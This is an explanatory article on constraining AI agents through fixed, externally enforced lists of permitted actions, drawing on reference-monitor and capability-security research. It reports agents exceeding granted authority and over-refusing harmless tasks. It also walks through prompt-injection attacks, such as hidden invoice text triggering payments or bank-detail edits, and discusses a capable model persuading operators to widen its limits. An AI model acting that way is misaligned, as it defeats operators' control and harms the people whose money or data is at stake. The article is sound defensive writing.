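# Limiting an AI system's authority with a fixed set of permitted actions enforced from outside

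## What it means to fix an AI system's permitted actions from outside

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, which are ordinary programs that search a database, send an email, run code or move money. A person gives the agent a task in plain language, and the model carries it out by calling one tool after another. Because the tools can change things in the world, whoever deploys an agent needs to limit what it can do. One way is to list in advance the actions the agent may take and have separate software block everything else. The method comes from computer security, which has dealt with untrustworthy users and programs for more than fifty years.

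A company can decide which actions to allow an AI system without first settling the open questions of what the system is capable of and what it tends to do. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommend restricting permissions partly for this reason.

### Where a check can sit

A language model only outputs text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states that "the model never runs anything on its own" and describes how the developer's application acts on the model's output. The developer gives the model a description of each tool, including its name and the arguments it takes. When the model responds with a request for a tool, the application reads the request, runs the operation and sends the result back as text. This repeats until the model responds without requesting a tool.

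So there is a gap between a request and its execution, and a program in that gap can inspect each request before anything happens. In AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, researchers at Amazon's cloud computing company argue for putting the controls at exactly this point. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, divide the process into three steps: propose, decide and execute. The model proposes an action from a finite vocabulary. A checker that contains no language model then computes

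$$\sigma(\text{action}, \text{arguments}, \text{context}) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{deny}\},$$

where the context includes things like the user's identity. If the answer is "allow", a third program turns the proposal into a real tool call. The model's text can change what goes into σ. It can't change σ.

A developer's application cannot always check a model's request to use a tool before the tool runs. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the application usually sees those requests only after the tools have run.

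### The invoice agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. The company is the operator, meaning the person or organisation that deploys the system and sets or changes what it may do. An action is anything the system does that can affect the world outside its own computation, usually a request to a tool (a tool call). The operator has written a permitted set with five entries, which list the actions the system may carry out and the limits on their arguments.

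| Permitted action | Limit on the arguments |
|---|---|
| Read invoices | Files in the invoice inbox |
| Look up a supplier record | Suppliers in the company's register |
| Edit a supplier record | Existing records, any field |
| Pay a supplier | Suppliers in the register, at most €500 per payment |
| Email staff | Addresses in the staff directory |

The enforcement point is the software or hardware outside the model that checks each proposed action and allows or refuses it. Suppose a stationery firm on the register sends a bill for €320. The model requests a payment, using the form that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives for such requests, a tool name followed by its inputs:

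```
"name": "pay_supplier",
"input": { "supplier_id": "S-114", "amount_eur": 320 }
```

The supplier is on the register and the amount is under the cap, so the enforcement point passes the call to the payment program. The next invoice carries a line of white text on a white background, invisible to a person but not to the model, which reads like an instruction from the finance department to settle an overdue balance at once. The model requests this:

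```
"name": "pay_supplier",
"input": { "supplier_id": "S-114", "amount_eur": 4800 }
```

The enforcement point blocks the request, so no money moves. The hidden line is a prompt injection, which is text in material the system reads that causes it to follow someone else's instructions. Bhattarai and Vu describe the same attack on an agent summarising a research paper, where white-on-white text contains instructions to read sensitive files and send them out.

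The check blocked the call without having to identify what went wrong. It would also have refused the call if the model had misread a decimal point, or if the supplier really was owed €4,800. In that last case someone in accounts has to make the payment, which is a drawback of the method.

Rules like this one are in commercial use. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* includes a sample rule, in AWS's open-source policy language Cedar, that allows a refund only when the user is "John" and the amount is below $500. The username comes from a login token that the model can't write. The amount comes from the model's request, so the rule caps it without assuming it is correct. The invoice rule is weaker than AWS's sample because it depends on a register that the agent is allowed to edit.

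A permission is an action the system may carry out directly. Its authority is all the effects it can cause, either directly or through other programs and people that respond to its actions. For example, an agent that can edit a supplier's bank details has some authority over where the money goes, even though the table of permitted actions has no row for that.

The trusted base is the set of components that must work correctly for the limit to hold. For the invoice agent, it includes the enforcement point, the stored list, the staff directory and the payment program. The purpose of the design is to keep the model out of this set.

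### What "external" and "fixed" require

A limit is external only if the check and the list of permitted actions both sit outside the model and nothing the model outputs can change them. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), a policy language and checker for agents, is a fairly strict example. The application installs the rules before the agent starts. The agent may ask for tools to run, but it can't change the policy or issue approvals, and text returned by a tool can't rewrite the rules. However, the boundary relies on object identity within a single Python process, which Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge does not isolate arbitrary Python code. An operator who let the agent run its own code in that process would put the list within the agent's reach.

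A second language model that judges the agent's requests isn't external in this sense, at least if it reads the same material, because text that misled the first model may also mislead the second.

Withholding permission is also different from withholding the means to act. Stix and colleagues describe a system that can read posts on a social media site but lacks permission to publish. That restriction is a limit if software blocks the publishing call, but it is closer to a request if the system holds a full login and only a policy document forbids publishing.

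A limit is fixed if the operator sets the list of permitted actions before the run and the system has no way to widen it. The operator can still leave details to be filled in during the run. In *Trident* (2026), rule templates exist before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. When the agent looks up a caterer in the company's vendor records, the monitor copies the account and contact from that record into the templates, without using a language model. The agent may then make one payment to that account and write to that contact. If a call matches no rule, it goes to the user, but only if it also passes a broader root policy. The monitor doesn't ask *Trident*'s policy language model for a new rule, because the model that plans the actions would then in effect control the policy.

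By November 2026, *ConfGuard* (2026), a paper on agents for industrial maintenance, described a deterministic policy outside the model as the dominant defence for agents. Fixing the permitted actions before the run is hard for general-purpose agents. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that a phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can state its permissions at installation, whereas a general-purpose agent gets its job from whatever the user types. The paper gives the example of a browser agent asked to post a comment on one software issue and then to summarise the issue. Only the first task needs write access to a comment box. The invoice agent avoids most of this trouble because its job is narrow and stays the same. An assistant that does anything its user asks needs either a new list for each task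 or one list so broad that it rules out little.

### Why training and instructions are a different kind of limit

The operator could have used a simpler measure, such as putting "never pay more than €500" in the agent's instructions or relying on the developer's training to make the model refuse suspicious payments. Both can make the model much less likely to propose an unwanted payment, but only the enforcement point controls which payments are carried out.

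Christodorescu and colleagues explain the difference in terms of the trusted base, the set of components that must work correctly. If an operator relies on training a model never to take some action, the model becomes part of that base, and the guarantee holds only with a probability that varies with the input and context. They imagine a monitor that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time. That might be tolerable against random accidents, but an attacker can search for the other 1%. Even a model that resisted 99.9% of injected instructions would follow about ten out of ten thousand.

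Written instructions have a further weakness, which is that the operator's rule and the text of the invoice reach the model as one stream of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, and an attacker can imitate whatever markers set the operator's words apart. Bhattarai and Vu turn this weakness into a theorem: if a system tells commands from data only by their content, some attacking text will make it treat data as a command with non-zero probability. They only sketch the proof, and a non-zero probability is compatible with a model that almost never fails. They say they are not claiming that every deployment will be compromised. The argument does support the narrower point that even a very low failure rate is different from a rule that software applies every time.

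Developers also cannot simply train models to ignore every instruction they find in a document. Christodorescu and colleagues note that agents often need to act on such instructions, for instance when reading a tool's documentation. Similarly, if an invoice asks the payer to quote a reference number, an agent paying it should do so.

For actions on the list, the model's training matters more than outside enforcement. Bhattarai and Vu separate authorisation security, meaning that forbidden actions don't happen, from overall safety, and claim only the first for their design. Someone with permission to send email can still send a harmful one. When the invoice agent writes to staff, the enforcement point checks the address, but the main safeguard against a false or manipulative message is the model's training.

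### The reference monitor

The design goes back to the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would be writing their own programs on it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the work of an expert panel on this problem. The panel assumed a malicious user who already has legitimate access and writes programs to subvert the operating system. Keeping outsiders out would not stop such a user, so the system has to limit what each running program can refer to, and those limits have to come from what the report calls "an external authority".

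The panel's answer was the concept of a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of the kinds of reference its user may make. In an AI system, the model corresponds to the user's program, its tool calls correspond to the references, and the list is the set of permitted actions. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements the concept.

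1. It must be tamper-proof. If someone can alter the mechanism, its verdicts mean nothing. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) adds that this covers alteration by hand as well as by program.
2. The system must always invoke it. If some programs run without the check, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

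Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell machine of the time. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but suspended that check whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf, which broke the second requirement. Treating the operating system as the checking mechanism would have broken the third, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. Much the same problem arises if a language model is counted as part of the check, since nobody can examine a large model's behaviour exhaustively either.

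Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms, three of which are most relevant here. Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its task needs. This is mainly meant to limit the damage from an accident or error, but it also reduces how much people have to audit when they suspect misuse. Complete mediation requires every action to pass through the enforcement point. Saltzer and Schroeder extended this requirement to start-up, recovery and maintenance, and they were wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since the permission may have changed.

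The third principle is refusal by default, which they called "fail-safe defaults" and credited to E. Glaser, who later chaired Anderson's panel. They argued that it makes mistakes easier to notice. If the operator forgets to list an action the invoice agent needs, the agent gets stuck and somebody complains. If the operator instead lists forbidden actions and forgets one, the agent can take that action, and perhaps nobody notices the omission until it does. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a current product that combines these ideas. A gateway between agents and their tools evaluates each request outside the agent's code. AWS explains that once an operator attaches a policy, the gateway blocks everything that no rule permits. This applies only to tool traffic that passes through the gateway.

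Anderson stated explicitly that the reference monitor depends on the system knowing for certain who each user is, on guards and locks protecting the equipment, on secure communications, and on working hardware. Applying it to agents adds further assumptions. In *Agenra*, the rule for sending a report relies on a staff directory for the recipient's address. Shivakumar and colleagues note that a compromised directory could supply the wrong address even while the monitor followed its rule correctly.

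## What the limit guarantees, and on what conditions

A check between a model and its tools guarantees that no action the check refuses will run, whatever the model outputs. The proof takes a few lines and assumes nothing about the model's capabilities or goals. But it relies on many assumptions about the software, tools and people around the model, and most doubts about the method are doubts about those assumptions.

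### The theorem and its proof

Bhattarai and Vu start from what they call a finite action calculus,

$$\mathcal{F} = (\mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{P}, \sigma).$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is a finite set of action types, such as "pay a supplier". $\mathcal{T}$ specifies the kinds of value that an action's arguments can take, and $\mathcal{P}$ contains the conditions that a policy can test, such as whether an amount is at most €500. $\sigma$ is the authorisation function introduced earlier, which allows or denies each request. The invoice agent has five action types but an enormous number of possible actions, because an email can contain any text. The operator therefore lists the types and uses $\sigma$ to check each individual action.

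Their theorem is that if $\sigma$ is deterministic, contains no language model and checks every action before it runs, then no sequence of model outputs can cause the execution of an action that is outside $\mathcal{A}$ or for which $\sigma$ returns "deny".

Bhattarai and Vu follow the theorem with an interpretation rather than a proof, but a proof by induction is short. Let $h_k$ be the trace (the ordered record of the actions taken in one run) after the model's $k$-th output, and let $c_k$ be the context at that moment. The next output $o_{k+1}$ changes the trace as follows:

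$$h_{k+1} = \begin{cases} h_k \text{ plus } (a, p) & \text{if } o_{k+1} \text{ requests } a \in \mathcal{A} \text{ with arguments } p \text{ and } \sigma(a, p, c_k) = \text{allow} \\ h_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Before the first output the trace is empty, so it contains no refused action. Suppose it contains none after $k$ outputs. The next output either leaves the trace unchanged or adds one action that $\sigma$ has just allowed, so the trace contains no refused action after $k+1$ outputs either. By induction, this holds for a run of any length. Complete mediation justifies the second line of the formula, because without it an output could cause an effect that the formula leaves out.

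The proof holds for every possible sequence of outputs $o_1, o_2, \ldots$, so it does not depend on how the model chooses them. It would still hold if a random number generator produced the outputs or an attacker typed them, or if the model were more capable or had worse intentions.

Other designs rely on the same reasoning. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) uses induction on the length of the trace. Its monitor uses a logic solver to check whether a proposed action contradicts fixed safety rules. If the action does, the monitor blocks it and the environment stays in its previous state. The proofs in *Trident* likewise allow for any answer that each model's interface permits.

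The guarantee covers each action only at the moment of the check, in the context as it then stands, and the agent's earlier actions can change that context. If a hidden instruction leads the invoice agent to edit a supplier's bank details and then pay that supplier €320, $\sigma$ allows both calls and the money goes to a thief, although the theorem holds throughout. The theorem also does not guarantee that the agent can do useful work, since a check that refuses every action satisfies it. Shivakumar and colleagues therefore examine separately whether a policy blocks forbidden effects and whether it lets legitimate workflows finish.

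For a list that never changes, it is fair to object that the theorem is true by definition, since a gate that runs only allowed actions runs only allowed actions. The theorem is still useful as a list of the places where a real system can break. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly describe several of their own results for a similar check as "direct consequences of explicit guards". They did this on purpose, so that people could test the guards one at a time, and for each result they name the failure that appears when a guard is missing. In their worked example, the software approves a transfer of 7,500 units of a digital currency to Alice. If it doesn't compare the transfer it is about to make with the approved one, someone can substitute Bob's account after the approval.

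It also stops being obvious once permissions change during a run. In *Trident*, rules become active as the agent looks things up, and the user can add new ones. The corresponding theorem is

$$\text{Enabled}(P_t) \subseteq \mathcal{E}_t \subseteq A(P_{\text{root}}).$$

The calls that the task policy enables at step $t$ lie within the set authorised by the policies written so far, and that authorised set lies within the root policy, the widest permitted set the operator has approved. Proving this requires checking all nine of the monitor's rules to show that, after the task starts, only an amendment confirmed by the user can enlarge the authorised set, and only within the root policy. A mistake in one rule could break the result. *Trident* checks the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. The Lean proof covers a mathematical model of the monitor, and *Trident* verifies only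 selected routines of the Python program that actually runs.

### The conditions

Bhattarai and Vu cover all this by requiring that $\sigma$ be "correctly implemented". For the invoice agent, that requirement and the assumptions around it amount to at least nine conditions.

| Concerns | Condition | A way it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The system | It affects the world only through proposed actions | The agent can run its own code and has found the bank password |
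| The enforcement | Every action passes through the check | Payments go through unchecked while the checking service restarts |
| The enforcement | Nobody can tamper with the check or the list | The agent can write to the file that stores the €500 cap |
| The enforcement | The check gives the right answer for every input | The check reads "4.800" as four euros eighty, and the bank reads it as 4,800 |
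| The enforcement | The call that runs is the call that the software checked | Another program changes the amount after the check |
| The enforcement | The facts that the check relies on are true | The staff directory contains an outsider's address |
| The enforcement | Each tool does what its description states and nothing else | The payment program pays twice when the bank is slow to reply |
| The operators | The list matches what they meant | They meant staff to control bank details, but allowed edits to any field |
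| The operators | They don't widen the list carelessly | Someone raises the cap for one urgent bill and never lowers it |

The text a model shows to people is its one output that never needs a tool. If the agent ends its run by asking a clerk to pay €4,800 by hand, and the clerk does so, money moves without a tool call. Shivakumar and colleagues assume that protected replies pass through the monitor, as emails and file changes do. Bhattarai and Vu propose labels that control which information may reach which reader. Such labels can stop a leak, but they can't control what a reader decides to do after reading an innocent-looking sentence.

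The gap between checking a call and running it is easy to overlook. *Trident* freezes a call's arguments before the check and keeps them fixed until the tool runs. Wu and colleagues go further and require the system to check the call, use up the permission and carry out the action in one indivisible step. In each of 100 tests, they sent 32 simultaneous requests to use a single-use permission, and exactly one succeeded. However, the tests kept their records in one computer's memory, and a bank's payment system would be a harder case.

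*Trident*'s proofs assume that every admitted call succeeds, but calls to real services sometimes fail. Shivakumar and colleagues drop that assumption by counting a failed attempt against the agent's quota, since the monitor can't determine whether a payment that timed out went through.

Shivakumar and colleagues show how an operator's list can fall short of what the operator meant. In their example, an agent should send Alice the public part of a private report, once. A rule that only public data may leave still lets the agent send her unrelated public text. They then require the message to come from the program that strips a document down to its public fields, but the agent can run that program on an attacker's document and send the result. A further rule, tying the program's input to the original report, closes the gap. The monitor works correctly at every stage but, as they write, "cannot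 enforce the missing rule".

The protection can also fail when a user approves a harmful call. *Trident* refers some calls to the user for approval. In one test, a coordinating agent delegated work to specialist agents, and the experimenters granted every approval request. About 1% of the attacks succeeded, each through a request that had displayed the attacker's call. The monitor enforced its rules in those runs, and the attacks succeeded because the experimenters approved the calls.

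### Whether capability comes back in through the conditions

None of the nine conditions is about how capable the model is. A capable model can still affect whether they hold by searching for flaws in the software and trying to persuade people. This is a serious objection, but its strength differs between the software and the people.

Any flaw in the check exists before the model sends its first request, so the model's capability affects only the chance that it finds the flaw. If someone has proved that a piece of code returns the right answer for every input, the model has no wrong answers to find in it. If people have only tested the code, they are relying on the model not being good enough at searching for flaws, which is close to their position with a model trained to behave. Bhattarai and Vu want a small trusted base, with verified parsers and memory-safe code, because the checker has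 to read text that an untrusted model wrote. Shivakumar and colleagues run a checking core whose functions have Lean proofs, but they still have to trust the Lean compiler, the tools themselves, and the Python layer that translates policies and passes calls to the core.

Persuasion is worse because it changes the condition itself. If the agent convinces the operator to raise the cap to €5,000, the check will correctly enforce the new cap. Nobody can prove that an operator will resist persuasion, but a company can reduce the risk by preventing the agent from communicating with anyone who can change the list of permitted actions.

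The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed this weakness of human gatekeepers in *Superintelligence* (2014). The book separates capability control, which limits what an AI system can do, from motivation selection, which shapes its goals. A fixed set of permitted actions is a form of capability control, close to what Bostrom called boxing, which confines a system to a few narrow channels to the outside world. It doesn't make the system less intelligent. Bostrom expected capability control to be a temporary help at best and thought lasting safety would have to come from the system's motivation.

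Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that people can't write down a language model's most useful abilities as readable rules, so they can't tell whether the model is aligned or just good at appearing aligned, and that this problem gets worse as models get stronger. Cheng says that permission controls, by contrast, "do not depend on the system's internal state". That is true of the theorem but too strong for the conditions it relies on, since a model's abilities and aims affect how hard anyone tries to undermine them. Cheng compares the approach with the protection of nuclear weapons, where states rely on physical barriers and on several people verifying each step, though states also vet the guards.

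The limit's reliability depends largely on how long people can keep its conditions true against a system that is better than they are at finding flaws and at persuasion. They could do so for a long time with an invoice agent that has five tools, a small checker and a cap that only the finance director can change. Bostrom was writing about systems far more capable than the people guarding them, and the case for relying on the conditions alone is much weaker for those systems.

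### Why a learned boundary can be forged

These conditions are demanding, but Bhattarai and Vu argue that no way of training the model to ignore instructions from the wrong place can give the same guarantee. They first define the requirements for properly separating commands from data. A trusted part of the system must label each input as "command" or "data" based on an authenticated channel, not on what the text looks like. The system must be able to check the label before anything runs, and no attacker's text may alter it. Finally, nothing labeled "data" may trigger an operation reserved for commands.

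A language model has no such label because it receives all its input as one stream of tokens. This is the basis of Bhattarai and Vu's theorem that, for any learned boundary, some attacking text has a non-zero probability of crossing it. An attacker can copy the markers around the operator's text, imitate the style of an internal notice, or run an automated search for strings that change the model's decision.

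"Non-zero probability" is a very weak conclusion, though. A language model normally samples each token from a distribution that gives every token some chance, so it has a non-zero probability of making almost any tool call on any input, even without an attacker. Guessing a 128-bit cryptographic key also has a non-zero probability of success, yet people consider such keys secure. Taken literally, the theorem doesn't distinguish a model that obeys one injected instruction in ten from one that almost never obeys them. Keys and models do differ in practice, because people can estimate from a key's length how much guessing it will withstand but have no comparable way to bound a trained model's failure rate against an attacker who keeps searching.

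The experiments in *Trident* fit that reading. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, with no added defence except the cloud provider's content filters at their lowest setting, resisted every attack in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for prompt injection. But it gave way to some attacks in ReplanInject, a newer benchmark in which many tasks require the agent to base its plan on text that the attacker has altered. The experiments left out the latest models because developers train these to resist both kinds of benchmark attack. So training can probably achieve a great deal, but a perfect score on one set of attacks doesn't guarantee a perfect score on another.

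### Authority that the model doesn't see

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue for outside enforcement on other grounds. Their starting point is where the harm lies. If a chatbot writes instructions for a crime, the harm is in the text, and a developer can collect examples of such text and train a model not to produce it. The string `delete_user(7731)` isn't harmful in itself. Whether it does harm depends on whether anyone gave the agent the authority to delete that user. Li and Zhao write $\text{auth}(a)$ for the authority that an action exercises and $A$ for the authority that the user granted (this $A$ is a different thing from Bhattarai and Vu's set of action types). An action stays within bounds when

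$$\text{auth}(a) \subseteq A.$$

They then define three coordinates, each equal to 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false:

$$\begin{aligned} C(a) &= \mathbf{1}[a \text{ accomplishes the user's intent}] && \text{(competence)} \\ R(a) &= \mathbf{1}[\text{auth}(a) \subseteq A] && \text{(restraint)} \\ B(a) &= \mathbf{1}[a \text{ does not obey an attacker}] && \text{(resistance)} \end{aligned}$$

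An action is safe in their sense, called action alignment, when all three equal 1. Paying the stationery firm's €320 bill passes all three. Refusing to pay it fails on competence. Paying €4,800 because of a hidden line in an invoice fails on restraint and resistance, and also on competence if the user never wanted the payment.

From this they show that the usual way of scoring agents doesn't measure whether an agent stayed within its grant. A typical benchmark records whether the agent refused malicious requests and complied with harmless ones. Suppose two agents complete the same harmless task, one with a tool limited to a single folder and the other with a tool that reaches the whole account. Both get full marks, although possibly only the first stayed within its grant. This part of the argument is sound, because any score that depends only on refusal and on the label "harmless" or "malicious"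 will be the same for both agents.

Li and Zhao's next inference is weaker. They correctly say that granted authority is absent from the model's output, but then conclude that it is also absent from the model's input. That is usually true of deployed agents, but an operator can change it.

Li and Zhao's evidence also conflates using more privilege than a task needs with exceeding the permissions granted. They cite *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark they helped write, which tests whether agents pick the narrowest sufficient capability for tasks in email, online shopping and file management. By their account, the strongest model chose wrongly on more than a third of requests in the first stage, and fewer than 15% of requests were completed with the least privilege from start to finish. But an agent that uses a broader tool than its task needs may still be within its grant, because the operator may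 have allowed that tool. Li and Zhao also suggest that agents choose broad tools because narrow ones require more arguments, such as a folder or an account name, and so take more work to call. If so, telling the model what it may do wouldn't remove the whole problem.

### Writing the grant into the prompt

The obvious way to test Li and Zhao's argument is to add the missing information to the input. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) does this by attaching permission labels to the user, the query, the available tools and the surrounding material, and it bases a training method on those labels.

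Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, measured the effect of stating explicitly what an agent is authorized to do. They studied three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, each with a second language model that approves or blocks proposed actions. On 128 software maintenance tasks, the approving models let through between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the benchmark allowed. Of the 143 such actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool's output. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files but didn't say to delete only the user's own. Using a stronger approving model didn't help. Codex's model missed 77 of 84 bad actions, and the stronger one missed 82. This supports Li and Zhao's diagnosis, since making a model more capable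 doesn't supply a rule that nobody has written down.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the permitted scope. The share of those 132 actions that the models failed to block fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the models also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Li and Zhao's claim that no training on inputs and outputs can produce restraint is therefore too strong, at least when the input includes the grant. With only 384 runs, however, the true failure rate could still be nearly 1%, and those tasks did not involve an attacker.

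Results are less encouraging when someone else's text is involved. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in April and May 2026 on 135 pairs of scenarios. The two halves of each pair differ only in one fact about authorisation, such as whether a verified colleague or an unverified outsider wrote a memo that asks for a client list. The model must act in one half and refuse in the other. Without any information about authorisation, models passed 5.8% of pairs, which is chance variation because both halves looked the same. With a list of the user's permissions and a trustworthy label on each document, they passed 49%. Even then, they failed to carry out 37% of the authorised requests, and their scores imply that in about one pair in seven they carried out both the permitted and the forbidden request. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) studied agents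 that receive their authorisation in ordinary language. The agents exceeded it in 23.5% of cases under everyday pressure and in 17.6% under malicious injection.

Writing the grant into the prompt also brings back the forgery problem, because the model then reads the grant in the same stream of text as the documents it processes. An invoice could contain the line "the payment limit is now €5,000". Siu and colleagues anticipated something like this and instructed the models to ignore any source labels that appear inside a document, but the models may not follow that instruction either.

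Once an operator has written the grant down, enforcing it from outside usually takes little further work. For example, one of the sentences that Yang and colleagues added permits deleting a file only if it is in the development area, belongs to a user called alex and is part of one named component. Ordinary software can check these three conditions before each deletion. As long as its records of location, owner and component are correct, it will refuse every deletion outside the scope, whereas the best of the three approving models still let 8% through.

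### Whether to remove the model's own defences

Li and Zhao also argue that if the guarantee comes from the enforcement point, operators can remove the defences that developers train into models and recover the ability lost to that training. They report that models trained to reject prompt injections failed at the first step of 47–77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the same models without that training. In one kind of attack, retrieved text asked the agent to demonstrate an account-deletion feature by deleting a real user. The model without the defensive training refused, but the model with it deleted the account in 78% of such attacks, apparently because the request contained none of the words it had learned to treat as suspicious.

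These results show that a particular defence can make an agent worse, but not that defences generally do. The Claude model that resisted every AgentDojo attack had only content filters at their lowest setting and its developer's training to protect it.

Their own coordinates also count against the conclusion. Comparing $\text{auth}(a)$ with $A$ ensures restraint but not resistance. Suppose a hidden line tells the invoice agent to change the stationery firm's bank details. The edit is on the list, so $R = 1$ and the check allows it, but the agent has obeyed an attacker, so $B = 0$. Li and Zhao want the enforcement point to also check where the controlling instruction came from, which would cover this case, but they list tracking instructions through several tools as an open problem. Siu and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. They could use a simple lookup to block actions outside a user's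 permissions, but they could not use an access list to identify which document had caused a call.

Enforcement can't make a model more competent either. Siu and colleagues calculated that blocking every unauthorised call would raise the pass rate only from 49% to 63%, because the models still left many authorised requests undone. Li and Zhao are right that a defence which makes a model refuse harmless work has a real drawback, and that a check at the boundary gives the operator more freedom to drop that defence. Whether to drop it depends on how much damage an attacker could do with the permitted actions. Dropping it risks little if the agent can only read invoices, but if the agent can edit bank details, the defence may be all that stops a hidden instruction from diverting a supplier's money.

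## Working out what the permitted actions let the system bring about

A hidden line in an invoice could lead the invoice agent to send a supplier's money to a thief, even if the agent makes only calls that the check allows. To find attacks like this in advance, an operator has to work out the agent's authority, which includes everything the agent can cause through the programs and people that respond to it. The operator can't work this out from the list of permitted actions alone, because the list leaves out those responses.

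### Permission and authority

The distinction between permission and authority comes from research on capability security, in which a program can use a file or another program only if it holds a reference to it. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), explain it with a Unix password file. Alice has permission to read the file and to send messages to Bob. Bob has no permission to read the file, but if Alice sends him copies of the text, he has authority to read it. His authority depends on both the permissions and Alice's behaviour, so he loses it if she stops forwarding the text, even though no permission has changed.

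Alan Karp gives an everyday example in a reply to Nicol (2026) in *Permity*, a thread on a mailing list about capabilities. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that holds a site's home page. Someone who checked only the permissions would conclude that the file is a safe place for secrets, but the web server shows the file's contents to every visitor.

This makes the principle of least privilege ambiguous. Miller and Shapiro say it is unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder meant the least permission or the least authority, and that "there is an enormous difference between the two". The invoice agent might meet the least-permission standard, since its job gives it some use for each of its five permissions, but it falls far short of the least-authority standard.

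### cp and cat

How a program receives its instructions affects how much authority it needs. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that both copy a file:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

When a user copies a file with `cp`, the shell (the program that reads what the user types) gives `cp` two file names as text. `cp` has to open the files itself, so it must be able to open any file that the user might name. When the user instead runs `cat` with its input and output redirected to files, the shell opens both files and gives them to `cat` already open, so `cat` needs access to nothing else.

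Ordinary systems run both `cat` and `cp` with all of the user's permissions. An operator could remove the permissions that `cat` doesn't need and it would still work, but `cp` would stop working without them.

Most tools for AI agents resemble `cp`. For example, the invoice agent sends the text `S-114` to a payment program that can pay any supplier in the register, and only that text determines who gets paid.

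### The confused deputy

A program that acts on other people's text can end up using its own permissions for their purposes. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers used the company's compiler, which could write debugging information to any file they named. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to record usage statistics in a file called STAT, so it gave the compiler permission to write to any file in STAT's directory. That directory also held the billing records, in a file called BILL. A customer who had learned that file's name told the compiler to put the debugging output there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

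According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler held authority from two sources, the company and the customer, and could not specify which one to use for a particular file. In *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), Miller, Yee and Shapiro define a deputy as a program that has to manage authority from several sources, and a confused deputy as one that someone has manipulated into using that authority inappropriately. They call authority "ambient" when a program exercises it without selecting it, as the compiler did.

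The obvious repairs didn't work. The compiler couldn't refuse to write to other directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there. A special rule for the file BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two sources of authority, but some programs soon needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

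Hardy's solution combines the name and the permission. The company gives the compiler a capability for STAT, which both identifies the file and authorises the compiler to write to it. The customer supplies another capability for the debugging output, so a customer who has no capability for BILL cannot direct the output there.

The invoice system contains two deputies, the payment program and the agent. The payment program can send the company's money to any bank account, and it takes the account number from a record that the agent can edit. The agent holds the company's permissions while it reads text written by outsiders. Capabilities could help with the payment program, for instance if only the finance department could supply a reference to an account. They help less with the agent, which rightly holds the company's capabilities and chooses among them after reading a supplier's text. The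 survey *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems* (Koepe, 2019) cites a proof that capabilities cannot prevent every attack.

It also isn't enough to require that authority only shrink as a request passes from one program to the next. *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026), a formal treatment of confused deputies, writes this rule as $C_{i+1} \subseteq C_i$, where each $C$ is a set of operations on resources. The rule limits which authority may be used in a step, but it doesn't identify a program that holds other authority of its own.

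### A formal definition

Miller first defined permission and authority informally. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, gave them mathematical definitions for a small programming language. A program in this language consists of objects, and an object's fields can hold references to other objects. As Koepe restates the definitions, an object has current permission on itself and on every object it holds a reference to. Its current authority, slightly simplified, is

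$$CA(P, \sigma, o) = \{\, o' : \text{some call to a method of } o \text{ changes a field of } o' \,\},$$

where $P$ is the program and $\sigma$ is its state at the time of the call.

Koepe's example has four objects. Object $a$ stores a number. Object $b$ holds a reference to $a$ and has a method that adds one to the number. Object $d$ holds a reference only to $b$ and calls that method, so $d$ has authority over $a$ without permission. Object $c$ holds a reference to $a$, but its own version of the method does nothing, so it has permission but no authority over $a$.

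Mark Miller, however, wrote in the thread Nicol started that "permission never exceeds authority". The apparent conflict is about whether to take an object's code into account. Anyone who can read $c$'s code can rule out an effect that its reference would otherwise allow. Nobody can rule out effects this way for a large language model, so an operator should count all of the model's permissions as authority.

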